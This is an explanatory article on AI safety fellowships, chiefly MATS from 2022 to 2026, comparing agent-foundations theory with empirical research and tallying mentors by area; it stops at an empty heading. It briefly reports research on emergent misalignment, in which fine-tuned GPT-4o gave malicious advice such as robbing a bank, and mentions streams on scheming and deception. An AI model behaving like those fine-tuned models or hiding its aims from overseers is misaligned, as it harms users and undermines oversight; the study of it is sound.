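# Agent foundations and empirical research in AI safety training programs, 2022–2026

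## How do new researchers enter AI safety, and what is agent foundations?

AI safety is research aimed at keeping AI systems from doing large unintended harm. Many people enter the field through training programs, fellowships of a few months in which newcomers do research under an experienced mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an essay on hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programs in 2026, a large number for such a small field. Some mentors work on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, decide, trust and pursue goals, independent of any particular AI system. Others run experiments on existing language models. The two kinds of research require quite different skills, and a few months are rarely enough to learn both.

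### From a first course to a fellowship

The usual route begins with an introductory course. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety online, offers courses of 25 to 40 hours, and most participants start with one on strategy for artificial general intelligence before they specialize. During BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* course, staff also look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships. A bootcamp can come next. ML4Good, which runs several, wants applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and are aiming for a fellowship, a job or a project of their own. Part-time research programs suit people who need to keep a job. SPAR, which accepts about one applicant in five, is the default choice among these programs, according to the *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. Many fellowships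 accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

MATS, a nonprofit that brings fellows to Berkeley and London, runs one of the best-known full-time programs. By early 2026, it had supported more than 500 researchers. The initials once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, the name used in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024). According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security.

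An applicant first chooses one or more tracks, which are the program's groupings of research areas. MATS has seven: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity. After the general application, only the remaining applicants to the Empirical track take standardized tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. All remaining applicants then apply to particular streams. A stream consists of one or more mentors, their research agenda, and the fellows assigned to it. The mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the applicants they want. Applicants rank the streams, and MATS matches the two sets of rankings so that each successful applicant gets a single offer.

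The main research phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. For the winter 2027 program, MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and computing. It does not require prior experience in machine learning. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and usually see a research manager as well. They write a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium.

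After the first three months or so, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about three in four go on to one. MATS estimates that extensions make up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. Fellows who leave look for a job or for a grant to continue on their own. About a tenth of alumni have helped found an organization or research team. MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

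### Why the mentor largely fixes what a fellow learns

Each stream has an agenda, and a fellow's project has to fit within it. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page describes a stream led by researchers from the AI company Anthropic, where mentors pitch projects at the start and fellows get about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Fellows can pitch ideas too. From the second week, each fellow has a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor and the "main decision-maker" on its milestones. Mentors set the general direction in a stream on scheming (when an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers) and in one on cybersecurity benchmarks, where fellows choose the tactics.

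Other mentors give fellows more freedom. One who supervises work on biological threats gives them wide latitude to choose a project, subject to agreement, and MATS expects fellows in general to become more independent over time. But even with these mentors, projects start from what the mentor knows and cares about. Mentors also have influence beyond the first phase, because a fellow needs the mentor's endorsement to get the extension. Fellows in the Anthropic stream often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or the nonprofit Redwood Research.

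Fellows may apply to as many streams as they like, but they can choose only from the streams on offer. A mathematician who wants to work on the theory of agents needs a mentor who works on it, and without one must take up something else or look outside the program.

### Agent foundations: when should one reasoner trust another?

*Why Agent Foundations?*, an introduction for newcomers, acknowledges that the field's questions can sound like odd pseudophilosophy. One of them is how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. This problem doesn't arise in textbook theories of rational choice, where the agent is outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as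 another physical object.

Abram Demski now mentors at MATS. The question on his MATS page, *Abram Demski*, is when one bounded reasoner should come to trust another. A bounded reasoner has limited time and computing power, so it can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. People face the same question about a capable AI system when they can't check its every step.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proposes that one agent trusts another when, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Applying this definition requires specifying which modifications are possible. The definition covers people deciding whether to leave an AI system as it is, and an AI system that has to let people correct it or shut it down. It also covers a single agent over time, if the agent today and the agent tomorrow are treated as two parties. The paper starts with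 this last case because a safe AI system that wanted to rewrite itself might not stay safe.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that picks a whole policy in advance, a table of what to do in every situation it might meet. Some entries in the table may be self-modifications, actions that force different behavior later on. For every policy π with such entries there is a policy eff(π) that looks the same from outside but contains no self-modification. Now assume that the environment is fair, meaning that it rewards an agent for what it does and ignores how the agent came to do it. Then the expected utility is the same for both:

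E(u | π) = E(u | eff(π))

So no self-modifying policy can do better than every policy that leaves the agent unchanged. The agent has no reason to modify itself, and it trusts its later self in the sense just defined.

Demski and colleagues do not think much of this result. One calculation settles every decision in advance, so no decision ever has to rely on another that was not foreseen. People facing a more capable AI lack that foresight. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can fall into traps. Suppose it must press a green or a red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between, and gets ten dollars for green twice, five for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red too, and it gets five dollars instead of ten. Such an agent might well want to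 rewrite itself. The paper rules out these traps by assumption and then proves that the agent would not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, but Demski and colleagues concede that the proof depends too heavily on this assumption.

An answer to the trust question would be a theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent built one way can trust an agent built another way, or a proof that it can't. Progress largely means replacing bold assumptions with more realistic ones.

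Demski's more recent work uses logical inductors, idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements they have not yet proved or refuted. For example, such a reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a far-off digit of π being a 7 if it can find no better way to predict the digit. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and a second represents the progress of AI. *what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post on a project of this kind with Anson Berns, describes a formal criterion of trustworthiness and positive and negative results about which proposals for an AI meet it. The setup has large gaps. For instance, it ignores self-fulfilling predictions, and checking the proofs by computer does not show whether the mathematics is a good model of the world.

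Researchers in the area disagree with outsiders about how much this matters. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that experiments have little to offer because the powerful agents do not exist yet and today's models do not show the phenomenon. Altair compares this work to that of Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is without running experiments. A long reply under the post objects that people and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like, and that if a theory explains nothing about either, there is little reason to believe it about anything else. The proof about self-modification can be checked without an experiment, but the objection has some force against the assumptions, because whether a real training environment is fair in the required sense is an empirical question.

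### Model-behavior work: teach a model one bad habit and see what else changes

Model-behavior researchers run experiments to find out how trained language models act and why. They study deception, the personas and character that models take on, and the side effects of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang's team, at OpenAI itself, tested how general the effect was. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had a model write 6,000 user questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set and then gave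 the resulting models 44 test questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

Every set of wrong answers produced broad misconduct. When a user wanted money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The models trained on correct answers did not misbehave this way, so fine-tuning alone cannot explain the misconduct. The team then looked inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity that they labeled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it improved the misaligned ones. A few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the misconduct.

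Later work has put numbers on the spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, define a persona as a consistent pattern of behavior that one can describe briefly, such as "unsafe". They fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice, among other things, and compared the share of unsafe answers on medicine with the share on other topics, such as do-it-yourself repairs. The two shares roughly obey

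Φ⁻¹(share elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(share on the training topic)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, a transformation that stretches out shares close to 0 or 100%. The slope β measures how quickly misconduct elsewhere rises as the model learns the bad habit. From medicine to repairs, one line fits all five models closely, with an R² of 0.97. The slope was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers of a model and 0.37 when they trained only the last three, which suggests a practical way to limit the spread. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe behavior.

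The experiment involves no theorem and did not require defining an agent first. A fellow with access to a model can run a version of it and have a result within weeks. Only more experiments, or a theory, could establish how far the result applies to much more capable systems.

### The neighboring areas

Model-behavior work is one part of empirical work, which here means all research whose main evidence is experiments on trained models. Interpretability is the study of how trained models work internally, and Wang's team used it to search for the toxic persona. Evaluations are tests of what models can do or tend to do, including demonstrations of dangerous behavior. Oversight and control is research on supervising models and limiting the harm an untrustworthy one could do. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety lists dozens of finer divisions, and many projects belong to more than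 one.

Theory is research whose main product is definitions, proofs or conceptual arguments, and agent foundations is only one part of it. The Theory track at MATS also includes work on the moral status of AI systems, and work on the mathematics of neural networks at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. Another stream studies AI systems that can prove their outputs correct, and its researchers often pair a theorem with an experiment. A fellow can therefore spend a whole program on theory without working on the trust question. MATS notes that theoretical work usually takes longer to produce results than empirical work, and expects many fellows on the track to keep refining their results after the program ends.

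### Two claims about the newcomers

One claim is that between 2022 and 2026 the training programs channeled newcomers away from agent foundations and toward experiments on trained models, especially work on model behavior. The number of fellows in agent foundations could have grown while their share fell, if the programs expanded fast enough. Even a fall in numbers would not show that the programs caused it, since applicants may have preferred other work.

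The other claim is that the field will lack theorists as a result. Even if the programs did steer people, the field might not lack theorists, because they can also come from university departments of mathematics, computer science, physics or philosophy. A shortage could also arise for reasons that have little to do with the programs, such as too few paid posts for the theorists they do train.

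## How can a list of mentors show where newcomers are sent?

MATS chooses its mentors first and then selects fellows to fit what those mentors want, according to its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program. The list of mentors is therefore a fairly good record of the places on offer. MATS's choices mattered for the whole field, since it had about 60 fellows when its staff counted about 500 technical researchers in AI safety. The staff acknowledged that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might steer the field unintentionally.

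Turning a list into a percentage means deciding what to count and how to classify it. Both decisions can change the answer a lot.

### What to count

Mentors are the easiest to count because programs publish their names, but some mentors take many more fellows than others. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, supervised 10 of the 63 fellows (16%), but was only one of 20 or 23 mentors (4 or 5%; the retrospective gives both totals). *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* also mentions a mentor who accepted no fellows because no applicant was good enough.

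The list of mentors can also change after it is announced. MATS named 17 mentors in one version of its call for winter 2023–24 and 22 in another. Only the longer version includes Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agents, so the number of agent foundations mentors depends on which version is used. The final list of 23 drops three names from the longer call and adds four. Names can change even when the total doesn't. For summer 2023, SERI MATS (the program's name at the time) announced 15 mentors, and 15 took part, but Claudia Shi had replaced Daniel Kokotajlo. In its first call, for summer 2022, MATS told mentors that they could leave whenever they wanted.

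Counting streams rather than mentors avoids counting a shared project twice. In winter 2022–23, for example, Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar ran one stream together on "consequentialist cognition", as a helper explained in a comment under the SERI MATS announcement. But counting streams gives a stream with one fellow as much weight as a stream with ten. Published figures also mix streams and mentors. When MATS calculated the number of fellows per mentor for winter 2024–25, it counted people who mentored together as one mentor.

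The number of fellows in each area is the closest measure of where newcomers go. In that same winter, interpretability researchers were 18% of the mentors but had 23% of the fellows, while governance researchers were 16% of the mentors and had 10% of the fellows. These counts depend on the stage of the program. Nanda admitted 30 people to a training phase in winter 2023–24 and kept 10 for the research phase, so counting trainees would triple the size of that stream. Fellows also do not always work on what their mentor is known for. In summer 2023, about a quarter of them reported total creative control over their research direction, and a few switched streams partway through.

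Finished projects show what people did, but many projects belong to more than one category, and some fellows never present their work. MATS reports that 52% of presentations in winter 2023–24 featured interpretability, although it put only 44% of the fellows' research in that area. Published papers have a different bias. MATS's *Winter 2023* lists eight papers from the winter 2022–23 cohort, and seven rest mainly on experiments. The eighth consists mostly of proofs, and shows that the usual ways of rewarding accuracy no longer make honesty the best policy for forecasters whose predictions affect the outcome. The list could give the impression that the cohort did hardly any theory.

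Theorists often publish their work in forum posts, so a count of papers is a poor measure of it. GreaterWrong's *SERI MATS*, an index of posts about the program, includes an illustrated guide to finite factored sets (a mathematical framework for reasoning about cause and time) and a post by Jeremy Gillen on softer forms of optimization, both from the winter of 2022–23.

### Why a share needs a number beside it

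Suppose a program with 17 mentors, four of them in agent foundations, grows to 100 mentors, roughly the size of a 2026 cohort according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. If the same four remain the only mentors in agent foundations, their share falls from 24% to 4%, but a newcomer who wants to work in that field still has four mentors to choose from. The program would need about 24 such mentors to keep the share constant.

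The number of mentors alone can also mislead. If agent foundations went from four mentors to eight, it would have doubled in size, but a given fellow's chance of working on it would have dropped from 24% to 8%, assuming all mentors took equally many fellows. The share of mentors is better evidence of where a program sends people, while the number matters more for how much theory the field can do. In a cohort of only 17 mentors, though, reclassifying one person changes the share by six percentage points.

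### Rules for classifying a mentor

MATS gives no breakdown by research area for winter 2022–23, so the coding below is this reference's own. It follows five rules:

1. Classify the project that the mentor offered in that cohort. Reputation and later work do not count, except as indirect evidence where the project itself is unclear.
2. Go by the main evidence the project would produce, whatever its vocabulary.
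3. Count theory as agent foundations only if it concerns agents in general. A conceptual argument about how language models might deceive their trainers is theory, but not agent foundations.
4. Give mentors who share a stream the same code.
5. Where a name is disputable, report the count with and without it.

The second rule matters for projects whose questions come from theory. In summer 2025, for example, Tim Chan asked how well isolated language models can predict each other when their interests partly conflict. The MATS project list describes this as research on acausal interactions, in which agents that cannot affect each other still take each other's likely choices into account. The idea comes from decision theory, but the project counts as empirical because it tests language models.

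MATS's categories are based more on subject than on method. In winter 2024–25, it defined "agency" as modeling optimal agents, how they interact, and how some can be aligned with others. In practice, the category covered agent foundations, cooperative AI, value learning (getting an AI system to learn what people want) and shard theory (an account of how training gives a system its values). MATS's *AI Agency* mentors work in very different ways. Michael Cohen looks for theoretically sound solutions to the control problem, while Max Kleiman-Weiner describes all of his work as "computational and empirical".

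The labels have also changed over time. MATS has had separate pages for agent foundations (*Agent foundations*) and value learning (*AI Value Alignment*). Someone who compared cohorts by label alone could find a rise or fall in agent foundations even if the mentors had stayed the same.

### The 17 mentors announced for winter 2022–23

SERI MATS announced 17 mentors for this cohort. The table shows how each is classified under the narrow definition of agent foundations and under MATS's later agency category.

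| Mentors | Work | Agent foundations | Agency category |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Abstraction and the structure of agents | Yes | Yes |
| Nate Soares, Vivek Hebbar | Consequentialist cognition | Yes | Yes |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Mathematical theory of bounded agents | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew Critch | Boundaries between agents | Disputable | Yes |
| Jesse Clifton | Cooperation between AI systems | No | Yes |
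| Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman | Concept extrapolation | No | Yes |
| Alex Turner, Quintin Pope | Shard theory | No | Yes |
| Beth Barnes, Owain Evans, Dan Hendrycks, Evan Hubinger, Victoria Krakovna, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo | Evaluations, interpretability, deception, governance and other work | No | No |

By the narrow count, 4 of the 17 mentors (24%) worked on agent foundations. Including Critch raises the count to 5 (29%). The agency category includes 10 of the 17 (59%). The same list can therefore support different claims about the mentors' work, depending on which category is used.

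Kosoy is the clearest case. Two forum posts from November 2022 that link to the announcement discuss Kosoy's PreDCA, a proposal for an AI that would identify its user and infer the user's goals by mathematical rules. On a later page, MATS describes the wider aim as a mathematical theory of rational agents with limited computing power, and asks for applicants who have already proved difficult original theorems.

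The stream led by Soares and Hebbar is harder to place. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* reproduces its application questions, which required applicants to attempt at least one of two main problems. One was to describe a scheme for an AI that would maximize the amount of diamond in the universe, given a computer of unlimited power. This is agent foundations, because it removes every practical limit and leaves only the question of how to give an agent a goal. The other was to take an existing proposal for aligning AI, describe the training process in detail, and examine arguments that it will fail. That is closer to theory about trained systems. MATS later described research by Hebbar and several colleagues as "empirical agent foundations", which makes the agent foundations label look even more doubtful. Since Soares and Hebbar shared a stream, the narrow count has to include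 both or neither. Without them, it is 2 of 17, or 12%. Counting them as one stream, and everyone else separately, gives 3 of 16, or 19%.

The coding for Wentworth and Critch is based on what they were publishing at the time, which is weaker evidence than a project description. Wentworth was studying which high-level concepts any agent would find useful, and what selection pressures imply about an agent's structure. Few people would dispute that this is agent foundations. Critch was writing about the boundaries that separate an agent from its surroundings, which also fits the definition. But he also worked on how many people and institutions might share control of AI, and had just co-founded a company, Encultured AI. A project on shared control or from the company would not count as agent foundations.

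The remaining agency mentors fit MATS's category better than the narrow definition. Clifton worked on mechanisms to help AI systems cooperate. Armstrong and Gorman were at Aligned AI, a company working on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept that an AI has learned to situations where its training doesn't determine what the concept means. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022) discusses a toy formalism and whether there is only one correct way to extend a concept. Some of this work is theoretical, but it aims at a method for getting trained systems to pursue the right goals, so it belongs under value learning.

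Turner is the clearest example of why the agency figure does not measure theory. He co-wrote three of the eight papers that MATS lists for the cohort, and all three are experimental. In one, the team found eleven internal channels that track the goal's location in a neural network that had learned to solve mazes, and they could partly control where the network went by changing these channels. If Pope's project was also experimental, removing both shard theory mentors leaves 8 of 17, or 47%.

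Among the other seven, Barnes and Evans worked on evaluations, and Nanda on interpretability. Hendrycks co-authored a benchmark of 134 text-based games that measures how often AI agents seek power or behave unethically. MATS counted its support for Ngo as support for governance research. Hubinger and Krakovna are harder to classify because both had written conceptual or mathematical work about how trained systems can go wrong, and Hubinger ran a stream called Deceptive AI. They might well belong in a count of all theory, which would then be higher than the count of agent foundations.

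MATS's final figures are 17 mentors and 58 fellows, but the 17 were not exactly the people on the announced list. Ngo took no fellows beyond the training phase, and the summer 2023 retrospective includes Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher who had not been announced, among the mentors returning from that winter. Replacing Ngo with Sharkey keeps the total at 17 and the narrow count at four, though there may have been other changes. Program records confirm that Wentworth, Soares and Hebbar mentored that winter, and Kosoy appears in a later list of returning mentors.

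The final figures do not show how many of the 58 fellows each mentor had. If the four agent-foundations mentors had an average number of fellows, they supervised about 14 in total, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The narrow count of 24% can be compared only with narrow counts from later cohorts. The 16% of mentors whom MATS placed in its agency category in winter 2024–25 corresponds to the 59%, and comparing it with the 24% instead would make a steep fall look mild.

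### What a list leaves out

A list of mentors does not show how many applicants each mentor rejected. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 429 applicants, and mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of those who applied to them. At those rates, a stream with three fellows might have rejected six people or more than a hundred. If agent foundations has few places, the list does not show whether many people wanted them. The list also omits rejected mentor applicants. For winter 2024–25, MATS accepted fewer than half of the 87 people who applied to be mentors.

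Even admitted fellows may have preferred a different stream. Of the 108 people who accepted places for summer 2026, 37% joined their first choice, and 22% joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. Another 17% joined a stream they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted any preferences. In winter 2022–23, applicants could also propose their own research without a mentor, although MATS expected to be more selective with them. A count by mentor would miss anyone admitted that way.

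Fellows also move on to other work. Jesse Hoogland was in Hubinger's stream in winter 2022–23. MATS reports in *Jesse Hoogland* that he became interested there in how AI systems develop during training, which led to a new research agenda. Thomas Larsen trained under Wentworth and then Soares, both coded above as agent-foundations mentors, but MATS reports that he later founded a policy organization and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI.

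Mentors can change research direction while staying on the list. By winter 2024–25, Turner's stream was still named "shard theory", but it mainly offered work on new techniques for steering language models and for confining particular abilities to known parts of a network. Applicants needed experience with machine learning projects and strong programming skills. Those who preferred theory could "maybe" help formalize shard theory. Comparing names would show no change between the two winters, so each cohort needs to be coded separately, based on the projects its mentors offered.

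## How did the mix of mentors and projects at MATS change from 2022 to 2026?

MATS had four agent foundations mentors in winter 2022–23 and one a year later. No later mentor list has more than two, although the program has grown to 100 mentors. Most places went to interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control, which together made up 79% of fellows' research by winter 2023–24. Streams on personas, character, or emergent misalignment (the broad misconduct that can follow narrow fine-tuning) began around 2025 and are still few.

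### The program's growth, cohort by cohort

MATS, then called SERI MATS, began in late 2021 and announced six mentors for its second round, held in summer 2022. In summer 2026, it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It also added an autumn program that year, going from two cohorts a year to three.

From winter 2022–23 to summer 2026, the number of mentors grew almost sixfold, from 17 to 100, while the number of fellows roughly doubled, from 58 to 120. The number of fellows per mentor fell from 3.4 to 1.2, partly because large streams now have many mentors who share fellows.

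The table covers every cohort with a list of names, all coded by the rules used for winter 2022–23. Percentages are shares of mentors unless otherwise noted, and "missing" marks a gap in the record.

| Cohort | Mentors | Fellows | Agent foundations (narrow) | Agency category | Largest areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 6 announced; final number missing | Missing | 1 (17%) | 2 (33%) | Missing |
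| Winter 2022–23 | 17 | 58 | 4 (24%) | 10 (59%) | Agency category |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 60 | 2 (13%) | 4 (27%) | Evaluations and demonstrations, about a third of projects; mechanistic interpretability, about a fifth |
| Winter 2023–24 | 23 | 63 | 1 (4%) | 4 (17%) | Interpretability 44%, evaluations 18%, oversight and control 17% of research |
| Summer 2024 | 40 | About 90 | Missing | Missing | Planned: interpretability 35%, oversight and control 27%, evaluations 17% of research; actual shares missing |
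| Winter 2024–25 | 38 | 77 | 1 (3%) | 6 (16%) | Oversight and control 31%, interpretability 23%, evaluations 22% of fellows |
| Summer 2025 | 57 | 98 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Winter 2026 | 46 confirmed early; final number missing | Missing | 0 | 3 (7%) | Empirical work, about 59% |
| Summer 2026 | 100 | 120 | At least 1 | Missing | Empirical track; share missing |
| Autumn 2026 | Missing | Missing | 2 streams; share missing | Missing | Empirical track; share missing |
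| Winter 2027 | 56 streams; number of mentors missing | Missing | 1 stream (2%) | At least 2 streams (4%) | Empirical track, 61% of streams |

The row for winter 2026 uses an early list of the 46 mentors MATS had confirmed by July 2025, about half a year before the program began. Others may have joined or dropped out afterward. The program's running totals don't establish how many fellows that cohort had. MATS counted 344 scholars up to November 2024, and MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* put the total at 527 in summer 2026. If the 344 already included the 77 people due to start in January 2025, subtracting the known cohorts in between leaves about 85 fellows for winter 2026. If it didn't, only 8 are left, which is hard to believe.

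### The fall came in 2023, before the program grew

The six mentors announced for summer 2022 were Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. Only Wentworth counts as agent foundations, though the agency category also includes Armstrong, who worked on value learning. The number of agent foundations mentors peaked at four the following winter and was one or two at the end of the period. This is a steep fall from winter 2022–23 but no decline from summer 2022.

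The largest change came between winter 2022–23 and summer 2023. Eight of the 17 mentors announced for the winter did not return: Armstrong, Barnes, Andrew Critch, Rebecca Gorman, Vanessa Kosoy, Richard Ngo, Quintin Pope and Nate Soares. All but Barnes and Ngo were in the agency category. The five new mentors, none of whom fit that category, were Ethan Perez, Jeffrey Ladish, Claudia Shi, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a researcher who goes by Janus. The category shrank from ten mentors to four, and the narrow count fell from four to two, Wentworth and Vivek Hebbar. The late substitution of Shi for Daniel Kokotajlo does not affect the count, since neither worked on agent foundations.

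By winter 2023–24, Wentworth and Hebbar had also left, and Kosoy had returned. When MATS opened applications in October 2023, it named 17 mentors. None worked on agent foundations, and only two, Jesse Clifton and Alex Turner, were in the agency category. The final list of 23 added Kosoy, who worked on agent foundations, and Caspar Oesterheld, who worked on mechanisms for cooperation between AI systems, bringing the agency category to four.

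Two names on this final list are open to dispute. Oesterheld has also published on decision theory, and counting that as agent foundations would make the count 2 of 23 (9%). David Dalrymple, known as davidad, asked applicants for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that mixes gradual change, sudden jumps and chance. His work is theory, but he aimed to verify that AI systems stay within safe limits, not to explain what agents are.

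The program's growth explains little of this first fall, in which the narrow share went from 24% to 4% in a year. If MATS had still had 17 mentors in winter 2023–24, Kosoy, the only narrow mentor left, would have been 6% of them. The loss of the other three therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the drop, and the program's growth by six mentors accounts for the rest.

The count is small enough, though, that how one stream is classified matters. Without Soares and Hebbar, whose stream is disputable, the count falls from two mentors in winter 2022–23 to one in summer 2023 and stays there the next winter. Agent foundations still declined in both number and share, but the number fell by only one mentor.

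After early 2024, however, the number of agent foundations mentors stayed between zero and two in the cohorts with usable lists, while the total number of mentors rose from 23 to 100. Most of the further decline in agent foundations' share came from this growth in the total.

### Evaluations, interpretability and control took most of the places

In summer 2023, about a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behavior. About a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the computations inside a network piece by piece. Six months later, interpretability made up 44% of fellows' research, compared with 18% for evaluations and 17% for oversight and control. The remaining 21% covered everything else, including agent foundations, cooperative AI and the theory of neural networks. MATS staff called this cohort their most heavily empirical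 up to then.

A few people account for much of the growth in interpretability. Neel Nanda had 10 fellows that winter and, according to MATS, had worked with about 60 by 2026, which would be more than a tenth of everyone who had trained there. For summer 2026, Nanda planned to take about 32 people into a five-week online trial before choosing who would continue. No agent foundations stream is known to have had nearly as many places.

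MATS thought that interpretability had become too large. It planned to cut interpretability to 35% of research in summer 2024, leave evaluations almost unchanged at 17%, and raise oversight and control to 27%. These three shares total 79%, the same as in the winter, so the plan moved places from one kind of empirical work to another and left nothing extra for theory. MATS based the plan on both the available mentors and its own research priorities, and it is unclear from the figures alone which mattered more.

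The actual breakdown for that summer is missing. By one count, mechanistic interpretability had 11 of 39 listed mentors, up from about 8 of 23 in the winter, but its share fell from 35% to 28%. MATS had 40 mentors and about 90 fellows. At least four of the mentors worked on governance, an area MATS had been trying to build up. MATS had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested in mentoring. It approached 25 before the 2024 programs.

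The list of streams for summer 2024 is missing, but MATS includes an agent foundations paper among the cohort's work, so it would be wrong to record a zero for the area. The paper, by Jack Foxabbott and colleagues, is about agents that reason about each other's beliefs. They extended a type of diagram that represents what each agent knows, chooses and wants, so that it covers agents that start from different assumptions about one another. They then proved that important kinds of equilibrium exist in these situations. The result concerns agents in general, so it meets the narrow definition of agent foundations. One co-author, Francis Rhys Ward, was a MATS mentor who also supervised evaluations of what models can do, so a count of mentors by their main area could miss a project like this.

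By winter 2024–25, 24 of MATS's 77 fellows (31%) worked on oversight and control, roughly double the year before, when the area's 17% share of research was equivalent to about 11 fellows. Interpretability fell from the equivalent of 28 fellows to 18 (23%), and evaluations had 17 (22%). Together, the three areas had 77% of the fellows, about the same share as a year earlier. Governance had 10%, leaving 13% for theory and all other areas.

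### What remained in the agency category

MATS put 6 of its 38 mentors (16%) and 10 of its 77 fellows (13%) in the agency category that winter. In November 2024, it listed Andreea Bobu, Alex Cloud, Michael Cohen, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Andi Peng and Turner as the mentors in this category. Of these, only Turner had been a mentor two years earlier, and Turner's stream now offered mainly experimental projects.

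Cohen is the only reasonable candidate for agent foundations, because much of Cohen's work on control concerns idealized agents. With Cohen included, the narrow count is 1 of 38 mentors (3%). In two years, the agency category's share of mentors had fallen to just over a quarter of its earlier level, and the narrow share to about a ninth.

The difference for newcomers was probably larger still. The six agency mentors had 10 fellows, an average of 1.7 each. If Cohen had an average number, about two fellows in the whole cohort worked on agent foundations, compared with an estimated 14 in winter 2022–23. Both estimates are rough, but the first can't be higher than 10, the total number of agency fellows.

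MATS's description of the area had also moved somewhat away from agent foundations. It first discussed AI models that become more agentic as they scale, rather than agents in general, and only then how to model optimal agents and their interactions. MATS used the same description for summer 2025, the last cohort known to have had an agency track.

### More mentors in 2025 and 2026, but few in agent foundations

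MATS's *Summer 2025* gives totals of 57 mentors and 98 fellows but does not break them down by area. The page describes five tracks, while the program's website listed a sixth, security, in July 2025. Adding a track does not necessarily reduce the number of theory mentors, but it does increase the total used to calculate their share.

The list of 46 mentors confirmed for winter 2026 gives only names, so the coding relies on what these people were known for and is less certain than the coding of projects. Nobody on the list clearly works on agent foundations. Three people might qualify, depending on what they offered: Oliver Richardson, who works on the mathematics of inconsistent beliefs; Michael Dennis, who uses game theory to design training environments; and Ward, who has worked on formal models of agents. Counting all three, the share would be 7%. The agency category can be tracked a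 little more reliably, because Turner, Cloud and Peng had all been in it a year before.

About 27 of the 46 mentors mainly ran experiments on trained models, and 11 worked on governance, forecasting or security. Another four, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, worked on the theory of neural networks. Hoogland and Murfet had first mentored in winter 2023–24, the cohort in which the number of agent foundations mentors fell to one. Some of the share that agent foundations lost therefore went to another kind of theory, the study of how networks learn and represent the world.

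Agent foundations reappeared under its own name in summer 2026, when Abram Demski offered a stream on trust and MATS listed agent foundations among the subjects its streams covered. Counting only Demski, agent foundations made up 1% of mentors, but the share could be higher if other streams also qualified.

MATS had eight streams on its Theory track for autumn 2026, including one from Demski and one from Ngo. Ngo's was about how to understand intelligence when agents model each other, threaten each other or merge. Ngo required no particular qualifications, and the stream may have been more conceptual than mathematical. But it concerned agents in general, so both count as agent foundations.

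MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists all the winter 2027 streams by track, with several under more than one track. Counting each stream once, there are 56, of which 34 (61%) are on the Empirical track and 6 (11%) are on the Theory track. Four of the theory streams are also listed as empirical, and the other two are Ngo's and the Alignment Research Center's. Demski's stream is not listed, so Ngo's is the only clear agent foundations stream (2% of the total). An agency category that also includes Team Shard, which continues the work of Turner and Cloud, has two streams.

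The other 20 streams (36%) are on neither the Empirical nor the Theory track. They cover policy, forecasting, security, physical defenses against pathogens and founding new organizations. MATS opened its biosecurity and field-building tracks only in autumn 2026. Part of the recent fall in agent foundations' share therefore comes from subjects that don't compete with it for the same kind of applicant. Without these 20 streams, Ngo's would still be only 1 of 36 (3%).

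### Personas, character and emergent misalignment arrived later

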